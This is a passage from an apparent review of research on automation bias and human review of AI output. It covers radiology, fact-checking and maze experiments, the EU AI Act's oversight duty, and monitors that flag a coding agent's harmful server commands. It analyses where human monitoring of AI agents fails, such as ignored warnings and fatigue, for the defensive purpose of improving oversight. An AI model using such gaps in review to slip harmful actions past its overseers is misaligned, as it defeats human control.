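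Much of this deference might have been reasonable at first. After ten correct suggestions in a row, someone with no prior idea of the system's accuracy should put the odds that the next is correct at 11 to 1. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. When the two disagree, the formula for disagreements gives odds of nearly 3 to 1 in the AI's favour. The experimenters had built up the system's credibility and then let it fail, which is likely to mislead any reviewer who learns from experience. The same could happen to the developer on the company server if an update made a reliable agent worse without anyone noticing.

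*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, while correct ones greatly improved it. Whether an AI like this helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Both effects could also occur if the professionals were rationally relying on a system that is usually right.

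A language model's advice could be harder to resist than a suggested rating because it comes with fluent reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but says none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. Trials of language models in medicine have more often measured whether access to a model helps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult a language model did not reason significantly better about written cases than those with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

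These physicians failed to benefit from good advice, the opposite of what happened with the mammograms. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The 2024 trial used GPT-4, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which help from GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

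### Whether the pair beats its better member

Several of these experiments measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, as did Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist questions, after a conversation with the AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Specialist questions, after online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (median score) | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
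| Judging job applicants, with the 85% AI | 72% | About 85% | 74% |
| Judging job applicants, with the nearly perfect AI | 72% | Over 99% | 85% |

In every row, people scored higher with the AI than without it but lower than the AI alone, although the differences for online research are too small to mean much. Introducing the AI would improve results at a company that had relied on people, but adding a human reviewer would worsen them at a company that had used the AI alone. Both companies could describe the same resulting arrangement as human oversight.

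The pattern extends beyond these five rows. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, person-AI pairs did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pair usually did worse than the AI when the AI was the better of the two, but it outperformed both when the person was better. Pairs tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and to gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

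The formula for disagreements gives one reason for this. When the person is usually more accurate than the AI, the AI is wrong in most disagreements, so overruling it usually helps. As the AI improves, the person is wrong in a growing share of disagreements, and a reviewer who overrules the AI as often as before starts to do harm. The division of labour may explain the better performance on creative tasks, since a person can let the AI write a draft and keep only what is good, but the meta-analysis can't establish this.

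The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed neither the average loss nor an average gain. All the experiments predate the current generation of AI. If reviewers still reduce accuracy when the AI is better than they are, they will do so on more tasks as more AI systems outperform them.

A reviewer and an AI fail by the standard of the rational model if together they do worse than the better of the two would alone. A rational reviewer who knew how accurate both were could always match the better one, by copying the AI or ignoring it. Falling short of the better one shows that review failed to beat the AI's unreviewed output only when the AI is the better one.

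Accuracy is also a poor measure of review when some errors are far worse than others. In the first month's figures for the server, 20 of the agent's 1,000 commands were harmful, and the developer stopped 12 of them. If the developer also refused 30 acceptable commands, the developer was right 96.2% of the time, while approving everything would have been right 98% of the time. The review therefore made things worse by the measure used in most of these experiments. But if missing a harmful command is as bad as 100 unnecessary refusals, approving everything would do as much harm as 2,000 unnecessary refusals, and the developer's decisions did as much as 830. The developer would still fall short of the rational model if evidence against the other eight commands was available.

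## Whether instructions, training and design change how reviewers respond

The easiest way to make the developer more careful would be a message explaining that people tend to trust automated systems too much. If automation bias works like the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even when people know about it, the agent's description of a folder will still seem convincing after the warning, though the developer might learn to check the folder anyway.

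### Messages about the AI's errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such messages in three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain. They call the messages warnings, but each described the AI in general and appeared once, before the task began.

Participants acted as doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples. Each sample mixed dark and light cells in a ratio of 80 to 20, 70 to 30 or 60 to 40, and the patient had the disease if a particular colour, say dark, was in the majority. For the first 60 samples, an AI's verdict appeared above the picture. The AI was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same ratio, such as 40% dark to 60% light. The experimenters then switched the AI off, and participants sorted 25 more samples alone. This tested whether people kept making the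 AI's mistake without its advice, which Vicente and Matute call inheriting its bias.

In Experiment 1, one group of students read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". Another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In Experiment 2, everyone read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, and half also read that "artificial intelligence systems are not infallible, they can also be biased". Experiment 3 repeated this and added a group that read the message about errors but never had an AI.

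| | Message | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample once the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2 (198 people online) | Nothing about errors | About 30% | About 28% |
| | AI can be wrong | About 17% | About 14% |
| Experiment 3 (243 people online) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
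| | AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| | AI can be wrong, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

The message had a statistically significant benefit in Experiment 2, but not in Experiment 3 while people had the AI's help. Those who had read it still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone.

The paper's other claims are less well supported. According to the abstract, stressing the AI's errors helped more than stressing its accuracy, but in Experiment 1 the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute also conclude from Experiment 3 that the message protected people once the AI was off. Their reason is that people who had read it did not differ significantly from those who never had an AI, while people who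 hadn't read it did. But testing the message's effect requires comparing the two groups that had used the AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

Experiments 2 and 3 used the same message and almost the same procedure, so averaging their results is reasonable. While the AI was on, people who had read the message made errors on about 24% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with about 32% for people who hadn't. The message is worth displaying because it prevented about a quarter of these errors, though most of them remained.

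Participants had little reason to defer to this AI. In Experiment 3, people working alone sorted about 97% of the first 60 samples correctly. Their odds of being right were roughly 30 to 1, while the AI's were 5 to 1. By the formula for disagreements, the AI had about a 1 in 7 chance of being right when its answer differed from a person's own judgment. The chance was no higher for samples with the closest ratios, where people were less accurate but the AI was wrong half the time.

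In Experiment 1, students who got no figure did not overestimate the AI either. They put its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 16.7% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they made the most errors. The message may therefore have worked by making people look at the cells before accepting the AI's verdict, since it seems not to have corrected a false belief about the AI's accuracy. In Experiment 2, 93% of those who had read the message said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes, compared with 82% of the others.

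Other research gives mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong advice even though the experimenters had explained its limitations. They also cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which a message about bias lowered people's trust in a fair model. A message that makes people suspicious of every AI will cause some of them to reject good advice.

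### Training, accountability and a second reviewer

Training has had an uneven effect. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors, probably because a recommendation reminds people of their training, and nothing reminds them when the aid fails to announce an event. A developer with such training might look inside "old-exports" before accepting the agent's description, but still click allow when the agent copies a password file and no red line appears.

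Letting people experience an aid's failures may work better than describing those failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnoses, though still not everything they should have. The experiment was small, but it recorded which information people opened, so the result doesn't depend on guessing why someone made an error.

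Job experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their less experienced colleagues, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half of the time when the AI was wrong.

The results on accountability conflict. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) found that students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. A similar demand had no significant effect on the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied, perhaps because pilots, unlike students, already answer for their decisions. If so, accountability will most help reviewers who currently bear none of the loss from a mistake, like the developer whose own threshold for checking was 20%. What reviewers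 answer for also matters, because a developer who has to account for every hour of delay will check less.

Many organisations add a second reviewer for important decisions. In Skitka's flight task, students with the aid missed 41% of unannounced events. If two people each missed that many independently, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time. Yet Skitka and colleagues found no benefit from a second person, so the misses can't have been independent. Both people had the same aid, and each could assume that the other was watching the gauges. Improved displays and explicit training to verify the automation's actions did not remove the bias in crews of students or professional pilots. A second reviewer would probably add more by working from different information, or without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

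*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces automation bias to the users, the technical design and the organisation around them. Messages and training address only the users.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the AI's answer

A designer can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. This affects whether reviewers check the evidence, because they need to look at it to form an opinion, and whether they believe the AI, because they can compare its answer with their own. For example, the approval prompt could show the developer the list of files in "old-exports" and ask whether the folder is in use before revealing the agent's claim that it is outdated.

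*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others meant to keep people from agreeing too quickly. One made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and the other showed it only on request. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Together, the three designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this share most. People who said they enjoyed demanding thought also benefited more than others, although the others may have needed more help.

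Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the same idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The task took them no longer, which surprised the researchers. The drawback was that they rejected some good advice, perhaps because they had become attached to their first answer.

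Whether judging first improves the result depends on who is more accurate. Weaker agreement with the AI helps when the reviewer alone is better than the AI, as in the Deusto experiments, but does harm when the AI is better and the reviewer overrules it. The reviewer must also be able to form a sound judgement without the AI. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues judged first and still did no better than if they had copied GPT-4.

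Forming an independent judgement on every command would also be much more work when an agent issues thousands of them. The reviewer would have to check every command, which would make the monitor pointless. The design suits a radiologist with forty scans better than a developer with a stream of prompts, unless the developer uses it only for actions that would be hard to undo.

### Explanations that make a check cheaper

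The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, an AI's explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, though designers often hope explanations will expose the AI's mistakes. By the c/L rule, an explanation should increase checking only if it lowers c, the burden of a check. An explanation that only makes the AI's answer sound sensible doesn't make the answer easier to check, and may persuade the reviewer not to check it.

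Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit, and some people also saw an explanation. In hard mazes, an explanation that drew the route made the suggestion much easier to check, because following a drawn route takes less effort than finding one, and people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the route. The benefit shrank when the researchers made explanations harder to use. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when more money was at stake. The rational model predicts all of these results.

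Medical images are harder to explain in this way. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The clinician still has the harder task of working out whether a highlighted area is a sign of pneumonia.

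The developer's red line shows what a useful explanation might be. The developer can confirm "Another program wrote to this folder an hour ago" in seconds, particularly if the line links to the file list with the newest files on top. Suppose this cuts the effort of a check to a fifth. The developer who stood to lose only 5 from a miss would then check whenever the chance of harm was above 4%, instead of 20%. Because the chance of harm after a warning is 15.4%, that developer would open every flagged folder. The company would stop 90 more commands without changing anyone's incentives or beliefs.

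This kind of explanation still affects only the reviewer's checking. It can't help the reviewer find an error if nothing on the screen indicates it, and a wrong explanation may lead the reviewer to check the one part of the evidence that looks fine.

### Planted errors

To keep screeners alert to rare dangers, airports use software that inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners then learn that the picture was a test. These tests are frequent enough to keep screeners looking, and they help screeners recognize threats by giving them practice and showing them every miss.

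Rarity by itself makes people miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues found in later experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), that people could tell targets from other objects just as well when targets were rare, but were less willing to report them. In signal detection terms, their criterion had changed but their sensitivity had not. Several attempts to correct this failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did work, and people kept the better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

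A lower criterion also produces more false alarms, such as more harmless suitcases opened at an airport. Whether planted errors are worth using therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary check, as do the reviewer's other decisions.

Planted fakes can also change what is rational for the reviewer. The developer in the earlier example loses only 5 from a miss and so ignores all 585 warnings, which costs the company 10,000. Suppose the company adds 100 fake harmful commands to the 10,000 real commands, and the developer finds missing a fake as unpleasant as missing a real harmful command. If the monitor flags 90 of the fakes, there are now 675 warnings, of which 180 (27%) concern a command the developer would regret approving. This is above the developer's threshold of 20%, so the developer checks every warning and stops the 90 real harmful commands too. The checks and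 the ten remaining misses cost the company 1,675.

The calculation fails if the developer can tell the fakes from real mistakes. A developer who learns that planted commands always mention a folder called "test" will catch those and go on approving the rest. The fakes also have to be harmless if they get through. In its experiment on approval prompts, Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. The experiment was meant to measure the testers, which may be the most dependable use of the fakes. Without planted errors, a company can't find out how many harmful commands its reviewers approve until something breaks.

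### Fewer and better targeted warnings

Removing poor warnings helps reviewers notice the rest, since they have fewer chances to habituate, and believe them, since a larger share are right. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same database of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital sorted its alerts into three levels and interrupted physicians only for the two most severe. Physicians there accepted 29% of interruptive alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. For the most severe combinations, the figures were 100% and 34%.

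The 100% is weak evidence that sorting helped, because at that level the software did not let physicians keep both drugs. The improvement for moderately severe alerts is better evidence, because physicians could override those. But the study compared two hospitals and did not assign physicians at random, so other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the improvement.

Blocking an action works whether or not the reviewer believes the warning, but it can be dangerous when the warning is wrong. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to an ordinary procedure or to an alert that almost entirely prevented them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians gave up the combination after 57% of the strong alerts, compared with 13.5% in the ordinary-procedure group. The researchers ended the trial early because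 four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

Showing fewer warnings also means missing some dangers, unless the monitor gets better. In the earlier example, the strictest of the three thresholds left 26 more harmful commands unflagged than the middle one. That is worthwhile only if the reviewer would have ignored the longer list. A more selective list also doesn't guarantee closer attention, as the group with only ten prompts in Yan's experiment showed.

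Reviewers would welcome help choosing what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade wrongly. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, so they show only which approaches people found tolerable. That still matters, because reviewers who hate the job are unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

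### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act adopts the simplest of these remedies in Article 14(4)(b), which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Act mentions no other cognitive bias, although overseers may be just as prone to algorithm aversion or confirmation bias, and its legislative history doesn't explain the choice.

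The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer that uses it, has a separate duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what they are held responsible for, and influences how tired they are. Although the text doesn't say so explicitly, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles, read together, can oblige deployers to address automation bias as well, at least where they control its causes.

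Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will think the duty in Article 14 only requires them to issue a notice. A paragraph in the manual might then be enough. The message in Experiment 3 at Deusto was similar to such a notice, and people who received it still made errors on 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which would be meaningless if a notice that changes nothing could satisfy it. They interpret the duty as requiring providers to take measures that reduce the bias.

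The concern is only with over-reliance, which gives providers a reason to encourage under-reliance. A provider worried about a fine could have the system express doubt about its own outputs, so that reviewers overrule it more often. Reviewers would catch more of its errors, and the provider would look compliant, even if the reviewer and the system together became less accurate. Rejecting good outputs would harm the deployer and the people affected, such as a patient who doesn't get a correct diagnosis. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this trade-off because they would rather have a person make a mistake than have a machine take over the decision.

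Proving a violation would also be difficult. One bad decision doesn't show bias, for the same reason that one ignored warning doesn't, and awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what a reviewer was told or at time stamps that show decisions made too fast. Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair as long as women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but a reviewer who accepts this result may have sensibly judged that the difference is too small to prove anything.

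The duty covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission estimated make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A provider may also decide that its system is exempt because, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can make a system decisive even when its provider meant it only as support. EU data protection law gives more weight to how a system is used in practice. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it, although a person formally decided on each loan. A deployer could therefore make its reviewers fully aware of automation bias and still have its decisions treated as automated under that law.

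The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A coding agent that tidies a company server would probably fall under neither category.

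When Laux and Ruschemeier wrote, the harmonised standards meant to set out how providers should comply were still unpublished. They proposed that these standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, so that the measures could change with the evidence. The most demanding version would require deployers to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias before relying on it. They doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose that expense on every high-risk system, and suggested a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, as a cheaper alternative.

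## Models of oversight built on measured behaviour

A company that tests its reviewers for automation bias also learns how they respond to warnings, and can design its oversight around those responses. If it instead assumes that they respond rationally, it may choose the wrong monitor.

### How the response changes the choice of monitor

Suppose the company with the server can choose between two monitors for the agent's 10,000 commands, 100 of which are harmful. Monitor A is the one from the earlier examples. Monitor B flags more of the harmful commands but raises more false alarms. As before, a check costs 1 and a missed harmful command costs 100.

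| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Safe commands flagged | 495 | 1,188 |
| Chance of harm after a warning | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Net benefit if the developer checks every warning | 8,415 | 8,613 |
| Share of warnings the developer checks (invented) | 60% | 50% |
| Net benefit at those rates | 5,049 | 4,306.5 |

The net benefit is the harm prevented minus the cost of the checks. By the c/L rule, a warning from either monitor is worth checking, so a rational developer checks them all, which makes B better. But if the developer checks 60% of A's warnings and only 50% of B's, A is better. These response rates are invented, but even a small difference would reverse the ranking. If the developer checks 60% of A's warnings, B is worse if they check fewer than 58.6% of its warnings.

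A difference in this direction is plausible because B's warnings are right only half as often as A's. The students who responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true would check 15.4% of A's warnings and 7.7% of B's, which would make A almost twice as valuable.

In a simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varies how often reviewers correct the real errors an AI flags. The starting assumption is 80%. If reviewers correct only 60%, a plan that relies on the AI's flags alone reaches its target in 17 jurisdictions. It also reaches its target in 17 if reviewers still correct 80% but the AI's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. The correction rate therefore matters about as much as the detection rate, but the simulation can't show which correction rate is realistic, because that requires observing reviewers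 at work.

### Measuring how people use an AI's probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) bases a design on such measurements. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the experiment with radiologists. The method applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The AI gives a probability, x, that the statement is true, and V(x) is the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x.

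The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, its more likely answer is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The design lets the AI decide a case when this probability is greater than V(x), and otherwise sends the case to a person.

A rational reviewer could always copy a calibrated AI, so V(x) would never be below max(x, 1 − x) and automation would never improve accuracy. If the measured V(x) is below that bound, people are falling short of the rational model. They may have ignored the probability, disbelieved it, skipped a search or misread what they found. The designer can decide who should handle the case without knowing which of these happened.

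To predict the results of untested designs, Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown. For example, people should do equally well when shown 70% whether that is the AI's own assessment or the average of two equally likely assessments, 50% and 90%. The assumption allows for biased reasoning and for people who make less effort when the AI seems sure.

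### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from a database of claims about Wikipedia content. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They learned the right answer after each statement and earned 35 cents for each one they got right, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy.

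They classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. The similar totals hide large differences between cases:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's answer is correct | Person's answer is correct, V(x) | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
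| 65% | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People were more accurate when x was between 33% and 69%, and the AI was more accurate outside that range. The best design therefore lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends the rest to people.

The shape of V(x) also shows whether to hide the AI's probability from people. Hiding it could help if a confident AI made them careless. If the AI rates some statements at 24% and others at 81%, in proportions that average 50%, people should be right 62% of the time when they see only the average and about 76% of the time when they see the separate figures. The curve of V(x) favoured separate figures throughout, so the best design shows people the AI's exact probability for every case they decide.

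In September 2024, the researchers tested five designs on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each design. The forecasts come from the V(x) measured in July.

| Design | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
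| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its individual probabilities | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. This is impressive for designs the researchers had not tried before, although the first design repeated the July experiment. The two designs with automation were also easier to forecast, because the AI decided more than half of the cases and the researchers already knew its accuracy on those.

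The forecasts were less accurate about the differences between designs. They implied that showing people the AI's probability would raise accuracy by 6.2 points, but the actual gain was only 3.5. A company using the forecasts to decide whether to buy the AI as an aid for its reviewers would have expected nearly twice the actual benefit.

When people decided every case with the AI's help, they were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, as in the experiments on human review described earlier. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy to 74.9%, above the AI's 73.3%. Almost all of this gain came from the division itself, since showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them added an insignificant 0.2 points.

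### Overconfidence and lost effort

V(x) shows that people underused the AI's information, but not why. They might have distrusted the AI, or trusted it about the right amount but been too sure of their own evidence. To distinguish these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities people reported with and without the AI's help.

In the simplest version of their estimates, participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, while a perfect reasoner would give each a weight of about 1. Suppose a statement is initially as likely to be true as false, a participant's search favours "true" by 3 to 1, and the AI favours "false" by 5 to 1. The right conclusion is "false", but the participant treats the search as evidence of 5.8 to 1 and the AI's probability as evidence of 3.6 to 1, and so answers "true". Weighing the search correctly would change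 the answer, because 3 is less than 3.6, but trusting the AI fully would not, because 5.8 is still more than 5.

Across the experiment, the full estimates also suggest that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. People remained overconfident even though they received feedback after every statement. When July's participants said they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time.

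The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own reading about the right weight and the AI's prediction far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overestimate themselves but be more open to it. If so, evidence of the AI's accuracy might help a radiologist, but an amateur fact-checker would need evidence of their own mistakes. A designer can't tell from V(x) which to provide, because undervaluing the AI and overvaluing one's own judgement can produce the same curve.

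Participants also made less effort when they saw the AI's probability. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave 50%. Showing the probability lowered the chance that people's own evidence pointed to the right answer by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but by 2.7 points for the few statements the AI rated below 25%. People may have saved time that they would otherwise have used poorly. The researchers did not preregister these analyses of overconfidence and effort, so the analyses are weaker evidence than the comparison of forecasts with results.

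### An estimate for a 2026 model

If V(x) describes people rather than a particular AI, a designer can reuse it when a better model appears. Agarwal and colleagues reused it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by collecting the model's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements. Sol, with web access, classified 86.4% of them correctly on its own.

With Sol, the best design would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the gain in accuracy over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. Requiring people to decide every case with Sol's probabilities in front of them would give an estimated accuracy of 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than letting Sol decide everything.

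No one in the experiment worked with Sol, and people might help it less than estimated. GPT-4o had no web access, so when its confidence was low, a participant could often settle the question with a search. Sol has already searched, and the statements on which its confidence is still low may be hard for people too. Sol is also probably more accurate than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

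### Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer

V(x) is an average over a whole session, but reviewers' behaviour can change as they work, as the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers suggests. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accounts for fatigue when deciding whether to send a case to a person or an AI.

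They assume that a person's accuracy first improves with practice and then declines along an S-shaped curve. If n is the number of cases the person has handled in the session, then:

before the peak: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²

after the peak: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the point of fastest decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 cases, falls to 85% after 75 and levels off near 70% after about 120. Only cases that go to the person count towards n, and the person does not recover until the next session.

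Each case sent to the person therefore makes later answers less reliable. Suppose the person has handled 75 cases and is 85% accurate, while the AI has an 80% chance of getting the next case right. Sending that case to the person gains 0.05 correct answers on average. But if the person must then handle ten harder cases, the extra work will reduce the expected number of correct answers on those ten by about 0.07. Letting the AI take the easier case is better overall, even though the person would be more accurate on it.

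The system learns this trade-off by trial and error. It receives the image to classify and the number of cases the person has handled. It earns a reward for each correct answer, whether from the person or the AI. A penalty keeps the share of cases that go to the person within set limits.

Zhang and colleagues compared the new system with four others that treat a person's accuracy as constant. They averaged each system's accuracy over every division of the work, from the person handling all the cases to the AI handling all of them. On photographs in 100 categories, the new system scored 74.0% and the best of the others scored 71.0%. On three other sets of images, including slides of colon tissue, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. In another test on the photographs, all the systems were trained for the particular pattern of fatigue being tested. The new system led by 5 points when the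 person tired quickly and by 0.8 points when the person barely tired.

All of these tests used a simulated reviewer. It gave the right answer with the probability set by the curve and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, whereas a real reviewer makes more mistakes on hard images than on easy ones. One test used a published curve of real radiologists' performance, in which the share of cancers they detected fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but a simulation still gave the answers. The results show that allowing for fatigue helps if people tire as assumed, but not that a real reviewer's accuracy follows the curve.

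In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) present a system that uses training data and whether a person's recent answers were right to learn how that person's accuracy changes, rather than assuming a curve. They looked for changes in accuracy among 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs, an easy task. Only 18 became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session. One of the 18 fell to about 15% accuracy around the hundredth photograph and then recovered fully, which Zhang's curve does not allow.

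Mou and colleagues trained their system on simulations of three of these workers, then tested it by replaying their real answers. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than a system that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning each worker's pattern in advance. In the simulated tests, withholding all feedback on the worker's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A company would seldom know a new reviewer's pattern beforehand, so it would depend more on feedback.

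Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system relying on feedback can't detect that a tired person has recovered once it has stopped sending them cases. The developer who stops opening folders after a run of false alarms has the same problem. An occasional extra check would help in both cases.

### When the mix of cases changes

The largest error among the fact-checking forecasts was for people working without the AI, who were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%. A change in the mix of cases probably explains the difference. For this forecast, the researchers set V(x) to 65%, the share of all statements that were true. In July, people had seen that figure only for statements on which the AI was rather unsure. In September, it applied to all the statements together, including many on which the AI was confident, and those were somewhat easier for people too.

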